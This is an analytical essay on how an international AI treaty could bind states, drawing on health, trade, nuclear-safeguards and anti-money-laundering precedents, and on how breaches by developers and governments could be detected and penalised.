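The Assembly adopted a larger set of amendments on 1 June 2024, after about eighteen months of negotiation. Among other changes, they created a category of alert called a "pandemic emergency". The WHO sent out formal notice on 19 September 2024. Members had until 19 July 2025 to object, and the amendments bound those that did not from 19 September 2025, as South Centre (2025), a think tank for developing countries, explains. Countries that had stayed outside the 2022 amendments kept the old timetable. They had until 19 March 2026 to object, and the changes would not bind them until September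 2026 (WHO, 2024).

The United States rejected the amendments to the International Health Regulations on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline. The US health department (HHS) and the State Department objected in a joint statement that the amendments expanded the WHO's authority, used vague terms and threatened American control of health policy. They added that the amendments would have bound the United States even though it was leaving the WHO. A few other countries also rejected the amendments. The United States had itself proposed amendments to the Regulations in January 2022.

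Some of the American criticism was wrong. HHS and its secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., claimed that the WHO would be able to order global lockdowns. Experts called this untrue in *RFK Jr., HHS Wrong About WHO Power Under Updated Global Health Regulations* (2025), a fact-check from the Annenberg Public Policy Center. The WHO's emergency recommendations remain non-binding, as the German Federal Ministry of Health explains in *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)*. The British government, which accepted all the amendments, told Parliament that the WHO cannot impose measures inside a country.

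The complaint about sovereignty is stronger when it concerns procedure. If silence counts as consent, a country can acquire a duty that its legislature never debated. Some constitutions prevent this. Germany needed a law to approve the amendments, and its cabinet adopted the bill three days before the deadline for objections.

The United States rejected only the amendments, so the earlier text still applied to it. The Regulations have no withdrawal clause, which makes the first deadline for opting out more important than it would be in an ordinary treaty.

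Amendments can take much longer when members have to accept them actively, as they do under the WHO's constitution. An amendment binds every member, even those that opposed it, once two-thirds of the Assembly adopt it and two-thirds of members accept it. One set, adopted in May 1998, took effect only in September 2005, according to the United Nations' *Amendments to articles 24 and 25 of the Constitution*. A note in the WHO's *Constitution of the World Health Organization* lists a 1965 amendment to Article 7 as still not in force.

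Aviation standards also bind states that do not object in time. No AI body has this power. Governments would first have to ratify a treaty creating it, and an important government could still reject a later rule in writing.

### Voluntary standards that another treaty makes binding

Codex Alimentarius food standards are voluntary, but the World Trade Organization (WTO) gave them legal weight in 1995 through its agreement on food safety and animal and plant health. Members must base their food safety measures on international standards where relevant ones exist, and the agreement names Codex as the source for food. WTO judges presume that a measure is lawful if it conforms to a Codex standard. A government that wants stricter protection needs a scientific justification, which another member can challenge.

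The European Union's ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones tested this system. In 1995 Codex members approved standards that allowed several of the hormones, by 33 votes to 29. The EU kept its ban, and the United States and Canada challenged it. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body held that members did not have to copy Codex standards exactly, but found against the EU because it had not based the ban on an adequate risk assessment. The EU still kept the ban, and the United States imposed retaliatory tariffs on about $117 million of European goods a year.

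A country consents to this arrangement once, when it joins the WTO, and Codex members can then adopt new standards against its wishes. To avoid following one, it must justify a different rule, accept trade retaliation or leave the WTO. Standards can also be harder to agree on when they carry legal weight. In 2012 Codex approved limits for another livestock drug, ractopamine, by 69 votes to 67.

The WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade has a similar clause for product regulations in general, so international AI standards might already matter if one country challenged another's rules on products that contain AI. But trade law mainly restrains governments that regulate. A country might have to defend an unusually strict safety test for imported models, but it wouldn't have to defend having no test. An AI standard could become a minimum only if another treaty required governments to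 enforce it.

### The Security Council

The Security Council can bind all 193 UN members because they agreed, in Article 25 of the UN Charter, to carry out its decisions. A decision needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes. Any permanent member (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States) can veto it by voting against it, but not by abstaining.

The UN Security Council usually deals with a particular country or conflict, but it has occasionally imposed general rules. Of these, Resolution 1540 is probably the closest precedent for AI. It requires every state to adopt laws prohibiting terrorists and other non-state groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The Council passed it in April 2004, seven months after President George W. Bush called for such a resolution, and it took effect without states having to ratify it.

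Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to develop biological weapons would fit this model well. States could not enter reservations or withdraw, and their Charter duties would override conflicting duties under other treaties. The main objection to this route is that fifteen governments would be legislating for all 193 UN members, with no way to opt out. The permanent members can veto rules they dislike, so everyone else has to persuade them. After Kratsios's speech in September, it is hard to imagine the United States letting the Council impose broad duties on AI developers, though a narrow rule on terrorism might have a chance.

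### The autonomous-weapons talks

Governments have spent more than a decade discussing autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This is a framework convention whose detailed rules are in protocols, one of which banned blinding laser weapons in 1995. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal.

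In 2023, states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) asked a group of experts to formulate elements of an instrument on AI weapons "without prejudging its nature" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). By September 2026, more than 70 countries thought the resulting draft was good enough to start negotiations. In October, Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador, proposed that governments complete a draft protocol by 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on AI weapons (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026).

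The parties met in Geneva in November and agreed on something weaker. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that experts will "elaborate" an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and that "elaborate" replaced "negotiate" after some countries objected. Governments will decide only after the drafting whether the text becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also lists Israel among the opponents. Campaigners had counted 98 countries that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument.

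The Swiss conference president, Julien Thöni, called the compromise a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that governments had not agreed to negotiate binding rules immediately.

Drafting the text before deciding whether it will be binding has some merit, because governments may find a binding text easier to accept once they can read it. But it also makes the drafting harder, because the experts will not know whether they are writing a guideline, where a word like "should" is acceptable, or a prohibition, where it is nearly useless. If governments choose a protocol, it will not bind anyone until six months after 20 states have consented, so it could not take effect before 2029 unless the experts finished early.

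The Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) calls for taking the issue to another forum. Campaigners against landmines succeeded with this approach in the 1990s, after the same convention had produced only partial restrictions. A separate process began in Canada in October 1996, and 122 countries signed a complete ban fourteen months later. More than 160 eventually joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not.

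### Whether AI moves too fast for treaties

The wait between a treaty's adoption and its entry into force varies more than critics assume when they make the common objection that the technology will have changed before an AI treaty takes effect.

| Rule | Adopted | In force | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council Resolution 1540 | April 2004 | April 2004 | None |
| Paris Agreement on climate change | December 2015 | November 2016 | 11 months |
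| 2024 amendments to the Health Regulations | June 2024 | September 2025, for most parties | Nearly 16 months |
| Climate convention | May 1992 | March 1994 | 22 months |
| High Seas Treaty | June 2023 | January 2026 | 31 months |
| Kyoto Protocol | December 1997 | February 2005 | 7 years 2 months |
| Amendments to Articles 24 and 25 of the WHO constitution | May 1998 | September 2005 | 7 years 4 months |

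The Paris Agreement was quicker than the opt-out rule, so an opt-out deadline is useful more because everyone knows the date in advance than because it is fast. These figures also leave out negotiation, which often takes longer. The statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency entered into force in July 1957, about three and a half years after President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the agency, although Völkerrechtsblog says the statute took many years to conclude. Three and a half years is fast for diplomacy but still very slow for frontier AI.

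Treaty drafters can reduce the problem by putting technical details in annexes that are easier to amend. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, lists the most dangerous chemicals in an annex that members can change without a new round of ratifications. After attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018, governments took until November 2019 to agree to add agents of this type to the list, but the change took effect just over six months later, in June 2020.

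Under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, if consensus fails, a two-thirds majority that includes most developed and most developing countries can tighten the limits on substances the protocol already covers. The new limits bind every party, including those that voted against them, six months after formal notice. Adding a new group of substances still requires an amendment that each country must ratify.

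An AI treaty could follow the same pattern. The main text might require a safety test for every model above a threshold of computing power, and an annex might specify the threshold and the test. If developers found a way to build equally dangerous models with half the computing power, the parties could vote to lower the threshold. Six months would still be a long time, so the treaty might also let a technical body make temporary changes. But an annex could not turn a duty to test into a ban on training, because that would be a new obligation and governments would want to consent to it separately.

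The objection about speed is therefore fairly strong against a treaty with fixed technical rules, but much weaker against one with stable duties and annexes that can be changed by majority vote. Persuading governments to accept changes made by majority vote is the harder problem.

### Strong duties or wide membership

Governments are more willing to join a treaty that demands little. The Kyoto Protocol imposed binding emission limits on a minority of countries, and the United States did not ratify it. The Paris Agreement attracted nearly every country by letting each choose its own target, which the country is not legally required to meet. The United States still left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

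Requiring consensus favours wide membership, because the text has to satisfy the most reluctant government. A core group can agree on stronger duties, but a demanding frontier AI treaty among 60 countries would leave out most of the leading developers if the United States and China did not join. A treaty that both would sign now might contain little more than promises to exchange information.

The Montreal Protocol combined strong duties with universal membership. It gave developing countries an extra ten years to comply and set up a fund to help them pay. It also restricted trade in the controlled substances with countries that stayed out, so joining protected a country's access to supplies and markets.

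An AI treaty could use similar incentives. It might help poorer members pay for testing, and it might restrict the sale of models and advanced chips to countries that refused to join. A small country that imports its AI would have good reason to sign. The restrictions would put much less pressure on the United States and China, because both make their own frontier models.

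## How breaches are detected and answered

When a binding rule is burdensome, whether a government complies depends largely on whether others can detect a breach and are willing to respond. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has binding rules and professional inspectors, but it depends on the UN Security Council for serious penalties. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, has no binding rules. It publishes a list of countries with weak controls, and most of those countries change their laws to get off it.

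### Nuclear safeguards

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 obliges every member without nuclear weapons to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA covering all its nuclear material. The member's government first declares how much uranium and plutonium it holds and where, describes the design of each facility, and then reports changes as they happen.

Inspectors check these declarations by comparing the government's reports with the operator's records, counting and weighing items, measuring radiation to confirm what a container holds, and taking samples for laboratory analysis. Seals and cameras monitor the material between visits. The agency aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount a state would need for one bomb (8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium). If the material could go into a weapon without much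 further processing, inspectors aim to detect the loss within about a month.

This kind of accounting works well for declared material. But after the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret enrichment programme while passing its routine inspections. The IAEA responded in 1997 with a model Additional Protocol. States that accept it declare more of their nuclear activities and let inspectors visit places outside the declared facilities, usually at 24 hours' notice. The protocol is optional, so a government that is hiding nuclear activities can decline it.

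When inspectors cannot reconcile the figures, the agency's Director General informs the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states. Under the standard agreement, the Board can act without proof of a weapon if the agency is unable to verify that no material has been diverted, so a government cannot avoid a finding just by refusing inspectors access. A majority of the governors voting can find a state in non-compliance. The agency's statute then requires the Board to report the matter to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly.

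The IAEA's own penalties are mild. The Board can cut off technical assistance and ask for the return of material and equipment the agency supplied, and member states can suspend a persistent offender. Trade sanctions must come from the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto them, or from governments acting on their own.

### Where the process stopped in North Korea

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. The inspectors' samples suggested several operations over a longer period, and therefore possibly more plutonium. American satellite photographs also showed two sites that appeared to hold undeclared nuclear waste.

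The IAEA took less than a year to detect the breach. In February 1993 it asked to inspect both sites. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the treaty. On 1 April the Board voted 28 to 2 to find North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement and referred the case to the Security Council.

In May 1993 the Security Council called on North Korea to reconsider leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and to honour its obligations, but imposed no penalty. China opposed sanctions. The following spring North Korea unloaded the fuel from its reactor without letting inspectors preserve the evidence of how it had run the reactor in earlier years. The United States then negotiated directly with North Korea, which agreed in October 1994 to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and a promise of two new reactors.

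The freeze lasted eight years but collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors and, in January 2003, announced that it was leaving the treaty. The Board referred the case to the Council again in February, and the Council again imposed no sanctions. It adopted broad sanctions only in October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test and thirteen and a half years after the first referral.

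By then the sanctions had to persuade North Korea to give up a weapon it already had, which is much harder than discouraging a government from building one. The inspectors had done most of their job. The process failed when other governments had to agree on a response. They were divided, partly because they feared a war or the collapse of the North Korean state.

### A blacklist without legal force

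The G7 countries created FATF in 1989. It has 39 members and a secretariat of about 65 people in Paris (Zerden, 2022, *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force*). Its recommendations include making terrorist financing a crime and requiring banks to verify their customers' identities. No treaty obliges anyone to follow them. Nine regional bodies have extended the same standards to more than 200 economies, most of which had no part in writing them.

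Officials from other governments grade each country's laws on a four-step scale from compliant to non-compliant, and separately assess how well the laws work. Countries with enough bad grades go to a review group. According to the Basel Institute on Governance's *How to predict grey listing for money laundering failures*, they then have a one-year observation period to fix the problems, and FATF gives priority to countries with at least $5 billion in financial sector assets. If progress is too slow, FATF may put the country on its public "grey list".

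A grey-listed country has promised to fix its deficiencies "within agreed timeframes" (FATF, *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring*, 2026), and FATF monitors it more closely in the meantime. FATF keeps a separate blacklist for countries that do not cooperate. It can ask its members to take countermeasures against those countries, but by 2020 it had done so only for Iran and North Korea, according to *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2020).

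The grey list does not bind banks, but national regulators require banks to examine risky customers more closely, and they fine banks that fail to do so. In a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center, Julia Morse, a political scientist who has studied the list closely, put the fines for weak money-laundering controls at close to $2 billion in 2021. Banks therefore need a way to decide which customers are risky, and FATF's grey list gives them a simple one.

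Suppose FATF lists Norland, and a Norland furniture maker is waiting for payment from a customer in Germany. The German bank's software now gives any payment to Norland a higher risk score. An employee asks for extra documents, and the money arrives two weeks late. Some foreign banks decide their business in Norland is too small to be worth the trouble and close their accounts with Norland's banks. Although banks don't usually want stricter regulation, Norland's banks then ask the finance ministry for it.

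Morse calls this unofficial market enforcement. Its great advantage is that governments don't have to vote for a penalty. A listed country also can't lobby FATF to stop the banks, because FATF never told them to act. FATF's recommendations aren't binding, but this enforcement still depends on binding national laws, because the banks are reacting to the risk of fines under those laws.

### What the listing did to national laws

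Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, concludes that listing significantly increased the number of states with laws against terrorist financing. In her UCLA talk, she described the main comparison, which followed listed and unlisted countries over time. After 60 months, the estimated probability of having adopted a strong law was about 25 per cent for unlisted countries and almost 100 per cent for listed ones.

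She also said that listed countries were eight times more likely to adopt such a law. This fits the other two figures, even though 100 is only four times 25, if "eight times" refers to the rate of adoption at any given moment. If 75 per cent of unlisted countries still have no strong law after five years, an eightfold rate would leave about 10 per cent of listed countries (0.75 to the power of eight) without one.

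The result is more striking because the countries that FATF went on to list started behind. In 2009, none of them had strong laws, whereas about 20 per cent of the countries it never listed did. The number of countries with such laws rose from about 20 in 2009 to more than 100 in 2015. Germany and Brazil, which FATF did not list, were slower to adopt such laws than many listed countries.

FATF did not choose countries at random, so part of the gap could have other causes. The selection probably hides the effect partly, because FATF lists countries that have made too little progress after being given time to reform. But a listed country also receives a detailed plan of what to fix, and FATF keeps it on the list until it has fixed those things. The plan and the attention might produce a law even if no bank reacted. Morse supports her own explanation by pointing out that the countries that complied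 fastest were those for which cross-border banking mattered most.

### Whether banks really punish listed countries

The evidence that listing affects financial flows is weaker than the evidence that it affects laws. Morse (2019) found that international bank lending to a country fell after listing. Case-Ruchala and Nance repeated the analysis and noticed that Morse's model dropped every observation missing a value for any control variable, which left only 10 of the 47 listed countries and 656 of 3,288 observations. When they removed the controls and used all 47 countries, the effect disappeared. They also found no effect on cross-border portfolio investment.

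Dropping the controls is a crude solution, since they are meant to separate the effect of listing from other influences. But the controls made almost no difference in the small sample, so the choice of countries seems to explain the original result.

Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) used newer data and two methods in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a working paper from the Inter-American Development Bank. They first compared each country's financial flows with an estimate of what they would have been without listing, and found that inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. They then tested for a sudden change at the date of publication, and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. The falls were concentrated in emerging and developing economies and in countries more open to trade and capital.

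These studies conflict less than they seem to. An effect concentrated in certain economies can vanish in an average over all listed countries, and a sudden drop on one date is easy to miss when comparing long periods. However, the studies do not settle the question of financial harm or show that the harm is large everywhere.

Fear of sanctions may also explain why listed governments reform. In 2000 FATF reviewed 29 jurisdictions and named 15 of them on an earlier version of the list, after publishing possible countermeasures that went as far as full economic sanctions. The Bahamas, the Cayman Islands, Liechtenstein and Panama quickly met all its demands. In *Studies in the Political Economy of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation*, Nershi (2021) combined data from similar unlisted countries to estimate how the listed ones would have fared without the listing. Over the following decade, GDP per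 capita was lower than estimated in a third of the countries she studied, mainly richer ones with large service sectors. Nershi attributes the list's success to the threat of coercion by FATF's powerful members. A government that remembers that period might reform quickly even if banks would have done little.

Listing is clearly associated with new laws, but laws can go unused, and none of this shows that listing reduces money laundering. Morse did not test for that, as Zerden notes and Morse herself acknowledges. Lagarda and Verastegui acknowledge the same limitation in their own work.

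### When a breach pays

A simple condition brings the two systems together. A state that cares only about material costs will comply if

g ≤ p × q × L

where g is what it gains from a breach, p is the chance that others detect the breach, q is the chance that they respond once they have detected it, and L is what the response costs the state. The right-hand side is the expected loss.

Suppose a breach is worth 100 to a government, inspectors have a 50% chance of detecting it, and sanctions would cost the government 500. If other governments impose sanctions for only 20% of detected breaches, the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.2 × 500 = 50, so the government still gains from the breach even though sanctions would cost five times what it is worth. If they impose sanctions for 50% of detected breaches, the expected loss rises to 125, which is more than the gain. The government breaks even when the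 rate is 40%.

Better inspections help less when q, the chance that a detected breach draws a response, is low. With q at 0.2, even certain detection would raise the expected loss only to 100, which equals the gain from the breach. This was roughly the problem with North Korea, where inspectors found the discrepancy quickly but the Security Council was unlikely to act on it. FATF has a much higher q because any of hundreds of banks can react on its own.

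FATF's weakness is that the loss a country suffers from being listed varies widely. Morse (2022) explains in *The Bankers' Blacklist* that listing has few financial consequences for Iran and North Korea because sanctions had already largely cut them off from global finance.

The condition leaves out much, including the harm that exposure can do to a government's reputation even if nobody imposes a penalty. If exposure alone causes a loss of R, the expected loss becomes p × (q × L + R). With q at 0.2 in the example, R would have to be at least 100 to prevent the breach. Some governments care that much about their reputation, but the ones that worry inspectors most probably don't.

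False accusations also weaken deterrence. Suppose inspectors wrongly accuse an honest government one time in ten, and others respond as they would to a real breach. Cheating then raises the chance of being accused by only 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. With q at 0.5, the deterrent falls from 125 to 100. Inspectors may also be unable to clear a government that has improved. Syria and Yemen both made significant reforms after FATF listed them, but Morse notes that they stayed on the list because the security situation prevented the on-site visits required for removal.

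The formula also assumes that the government is able to comply. A finance ministry without enough trained staff cannot supervise its banks properly however large the penalty, and losing foreign lending may leave it with even less money to hire them. Training and funding would do more than a penalty to help such a country comply.

Two other assumptions matter particularly for dangerous technology. The first is that the values are what a government believes them to be, so a feared penalty can work even if the real one is small, as may have happened with the grey list. The second is that the values can change after the breach. Once North Korea had a bomb, putting pressure on it became more dangerous for everyone else, so the response to a breach of a rule against building something powerful has to come before it is finished.

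### What an inspector could see in AI

An AI inspector would have a harder job than a nuclear inspector, because copying a model leaves the original in place, while taking plutonium from a store leaves some missing. Computing hardware is the best physical equivalent to nuclear material, because training a frontier model takes large numbers of advanced chips, which few factories can make, in buildings that use a lot of electricity.

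Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assesses 20 ways of monitoring or controlling this hardware. He rates each as usable now, needing only engineering work ("near-term"), needing research and development, or purely speculative. The ratings below are his, as of April 2026.

| What an inspector wants to know or do | Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find large data centres | Electricity use and heat signatures | Usable now for rough detection | Cannot distinguish AI training from, say, climate simulation |
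| See who used cloud computing, and how much | Providers' billing and technical records | Usable now | Misses privately owned data centres and work split between providers |
| Examine a site | Physical inspection | Usable now | Takes many staff and leaves gaps between visits |
| Locate individual chips | Registries and timed signals to nearby servers | Near-term | Strong protection against tampering needs more research |
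| Measure the computing a training run used | Meters built into chips | Needs research and development | No working prototype |
| Confirm how a developer trained a model | Cryptographic training records | Needs research and development | Nobody has shown a method to be both secure and efficient |
| Confirm that a developer ran a particular safety test | Protected areas inside chips that certify what they run | Needs research and development | Current versions do not cover many AI chips working together |
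| Block a run until several governments approve it | Shared cryptographic keys | Speculative | No prototype |

The detection methods that work now mostly reveal how much computing a site can do. Suppose a treaty requires an outside safety test for any model trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and an inspector visits a data centre with 100,000 chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, roughly the rate of an Nvidia H100 in training, the site performs 4 × 10^19 a second. It could cross the threshold in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

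The inspector can establish this by counting chips and reading the electricity meter. But the inspector needs the developer's records to tell whether the developer spent those 29 days training one large model, training many small ones or answering customers' questions, and a developer that wants to cheat can edit those records.

Comparing records from the electricity company, the cloud provider and the chip supplier would make cheating harder, because the developer does not control them. Ansari reports that software can identify AI training from a computing cluster's power use, network traffic and similar signals with 95 per cent accuracy. But researchers achieved this in cooperative conditions, and nobody has systematically tested it against a developer trying to disguise its work. Ansari also finds that the rules in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied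 on developers' own figures for computing power.

Meters inside the chips would work much better. According to estimates that Ansari cites, leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop them, and enough of the new chips would take another four years to enter use. If work began now, metering would therefore become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari worries that by then chip manufacturing may have spread to more countries, making it harder to get the meters into every advanced chip.

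The right security standard also depends on who might cheat. A company would find it hard to modify thousands of chips without an employee telling someone. A government could seize the chips, take them to a military laboratory and spend years learning to falsify the meter readings. Ansari argues that AI verification should aim for hardware that shows signs of tampering, as the IAEA's seals do, because no hardware is likely to be tamper-proof against a determined state. This seems right, but the approach only works if someone acts on those signs.

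Even perfect measurement of computing power would fail to detect some dangerous models. Developers can raise capabilities without a training run above the threshold by training a smaller model to imitate a larger one, giving an existing model a little extra training, or letting a model use more computing power when it answers. Algorithms also improve, so the same amount of computing power produces better models every year.

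Testing the model itself addresses part of this gap. An inspector with access could check whether it helps with making a biological weapon or breaking into a network. Finding that it does is strong evidence, but a tester who finds nothing may have failed to find the right approach. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) want to be able to stop dangerous training runs. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, they prefer limits on computing power because tests cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of. They would still use tests to decide when to lower the limit.

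A developer might also submit a different model from the one it uses. An inspector could check by comparing a digital fingerprint of the tested version with that of the version in operation, but only with continuing access to the developer's systems. At the Security Council in September, Clement Delangue proposed sharing full activity records for AI agents, which would help an inspector establish what happened during an incident.

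Under a treaty signed today, inspectors could confirm the location and approximate size of declared data centres, look for large undeclared ones, and test models that developers handed over. Checking compliance with rules on how a model is trained, or with limits on the computing power used in each run, would depend heavily on the developer's honesty. Al Ramiah and colleagues favour chips that stop working at a set limit, which would prevent some breaches instead of punishing them, but they acknowledge that neither the technology nor the political will is in place.

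### Who could impose a loss

If the United States or China committed a breach, finding someone to act on it would be harder than detecting it. Both have a veto in the Security Council, so enforcement through the Council, which stalled over North Korea, would be blocked from the start.

It is hard to imagine America's allies Taiwan and the Netherlands cutting off American companies over a missed safety test, because both rely on American military protection. In principle, they have considerable power over AI hardware. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the chips themselves. China has shown that it can hurt American industry. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and Washington soon negotiated. China might be willing to restrict exports again over AI, though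 the United States could retaliate and is looking for other suppliers.

The main pressure on China comes from the export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment that the United States introduced in October 2022. Ansari cites an assessment that they have been "mostly successful", despite smuggling through other countries. Morse's observation about Iran applies here in a milder form, because the United States cannot threaten China with the loss of chips that it already refuses to sell. It could offer to relax the controls in return for compliance, and then threaten to restore them. That would give China something to lose, but it would also mean selling advanced chips to a rival before knowing whether it would keep its promise.

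If one of the two stops complying, the most credible response may be for the other to stop too. No international body has to approve this, and the responding country doesn't have to damage its own trade, so q could be high. L would be the value each side puts on the other's restraint, which would be large for Beijing if it really feared an uncontrolled American system. The threat would fail if either government thought a few months of secret work could give it a decisive lead, because g would then exceed almost any loss the other could impose. Breaches would also have to be detected within weeks, and present methods may not be able to do that for anything less obvious than a new data centre.

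Companies are easier to punish than great powers. A company's home government can prosecute it, cloud providers can suspend its account, and authorities in large markets can bar it from selling there. Under the AI Act, the European Union can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

Even a fine of this size may not deter a breach. A hypothetical developer with revenue of €50 billion might expect to earn an extra €1 billion by skipping a required test and releasing its model two months early. The maximum fine is €1.5 billion. If the chance of detection is 0.8 and the chance of a full fine after detection is 0.5, the expected loss is €600 million, so the developer can still expect to profit from skipping the test. Exclusion from the European market would change the calculation, but regulators might hesitate to remove a product that millions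 of people and businesses use.

An international body could instead copy FATF and publish a list of developers or countries that fail to meet safety standards. This would need no inspectors with legal powers and no vote on penalties. But banks avoid listed countries because regulators may fine them for doing business there carelessly. Buyers of AI models usually have no similar reason to avoid a listed developer, and might even be attracted to a model that failed safety tests because it was too capable. The list would have more effect if national laws required cloud providers, insurers or large business customers to check it.

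The list would still work best against developers that depend on outside suppliers and foreign customers. A medium-sized developer that rents its chips and sells mostly abroad could lose both within weeks. A leading American or Chinese company with its own data centres, a large home market and a supportive government could probably wait for the list to change.

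## What binding force adds in practice

Countries find it hard to organise penalties against one another, so it matters whether governments need the threat of a penalty to keep their promises. Scholars have disagreed about this since the early 1990s. Some think most governments try to comply, and fail mainly because rules are unclear or officials lack the means to carry them out. Others think governments comply easily because they rarely promise anything difficult.

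### Unclear rules or undemanding ones

In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) assume that governments generally do what they have agreed to do. They don't claim to have proved this, and they doubt that anyone could. For instance, they question how a researcher would weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They adopt the assumption because it is useful to people trying to improve compliance, and they give several reasons to find it plausible.

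Bureaucracies follow treaty rules by default, partly because officials have little time to recalculate the costs and benefits of every duty. An official who wants to break a rule has to persuade the others. Governments also help to write the treaties they join. Before the talks on the ozone layer, the American position needed clearance from the Commerce and Energy departments, the Environmental Protection Agency, NASA and several other offices. By the time a treaty exists, many of the officials who might have obstructed it have helped to shape it.

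On this view, most breaches come from vague wording, a lack of capacity, or social and economic changes that a government cannot control. Suppose an AI treaty requires "adequate" tests of frontier models, and Norland has only two officials who understand such tests. Norland may fall short because nobody agrees on what "adequate" means, or because two people cannot do the work. Clearer rules, funding and a procedure for settling disputes might solve these problems, but sanctions would not.

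Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states usually comply with treaties but think this proves very little. They imagine a school board member whose district has cut its orchestras' rehearsals by 75 per cent. She attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, hears about equally few mistakes in both, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But her district's orchestras may have switched to easier music. Governments choose their treaties in much the same way, so a low number of breaches is uninformative unless one knows how much the treaties demand. Downs and colleagues call this the depth of cooperation, meaning how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

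Deeper treaties need stronger penalties, and a repeated game shows why. If one government cheats, the others abandon the treaty for a while, and the cheat loses the benefits of cooperation during that time. In simplified form, the treaty holds if

T ≤ B × (d + d² + … + dᵏ)

where T is the one-off gain from cheating, B is what the treaty is worth to the government in each period, k is the number of periods for which the others stay away, and d is how much the government values the next period compared with this one.

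In an invented example, the discount factor d is 0.95 and a cheat loses B = 10 in each period of punishment. Over two periods, the loss is worth about 18.5 today, which is enough to deter a breach worth 18. A more ambitious treaty might raise B to 20 but raise the gain from cheating to 400. Even if the others left forever, the cheat would lose only 380, so the treaty would collapse.

Downs and colleagues give an example in which two countries begin with tariffs of 100 per cent. Two periods of punishment for cheating are enough to support a 5 per cent cut. No punishment of this kind, however long, can support a cut of more than about 37 per cent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty. An AI treaty that only required governments to share incident reports would be relatively easy to enforce this way, while one that required them to hold back their leading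 developers for six months would be very hard to enforce.

High compliance is consistent with both theories, so we need other evidence to decide between them. If Chayes and Chayes are right, many demanding treaties should work without penalties, and breaches should occur mainly under vague clauses and in countries with weak administrations. If their critics are right, more demanding treaties should carry heavier penalties, and we should see capable governments break clear rules when they benefit from doing so.

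The history of trade law fits the critics' prediction. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which preceded the World Trade Organization, a government could block a ruling against itself, and members used sanctions only once. When members took on much more demanding obligations in the 1990s, they also removed the veto. Capable governments have also cheated. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s limited the size of warships, and Downs and colleagues report that Japan's cruiser *Atago* was 20 per cent larger than announced. Two American aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over the limit, but the US Navy relied on a clause that allowed extra weight for protection against air and submarine attack. That case looks more like the arguments over wording that Chayes and Chayes describe.

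This evidence is not decisive. The trade case shows that governments thought they needed penalties, but they may have been wrong. The arms treaties from the end of the Cold War are also an exception, because they made deep cuts without any provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues discount them because the Soviet Union was changing so much that it might have disarmed anyway. They may be right, but a critic could explain away almost any successful treaty in the same way.

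The two theories may apply to different countries. Most governments that joined an AI treaty would have few people able to test a frontier model, so help would do more for them than threats. The United States and China have people who can do this, and they would gain much more from cheating.

### Members that would have complied anyway

Governments choose both how demanding to make a treaty and whether to join it. The states that join may therefore be the ones that would have behaved well anyway, a problem known as selection. The European Union, the first to ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention, already had its own AI Act. If the EU regulates AI carefully over the next five years, little of that will be due to the convention.

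Political scientists have debated selection closely in the case of Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty. A government that accepts this article promises not to restrict current payments abroad, such as payments for imports. The IMF does not directly reward governments for accepting it or punish them for staying out, so the article is a fairly good test of what a legal promise does by itself.

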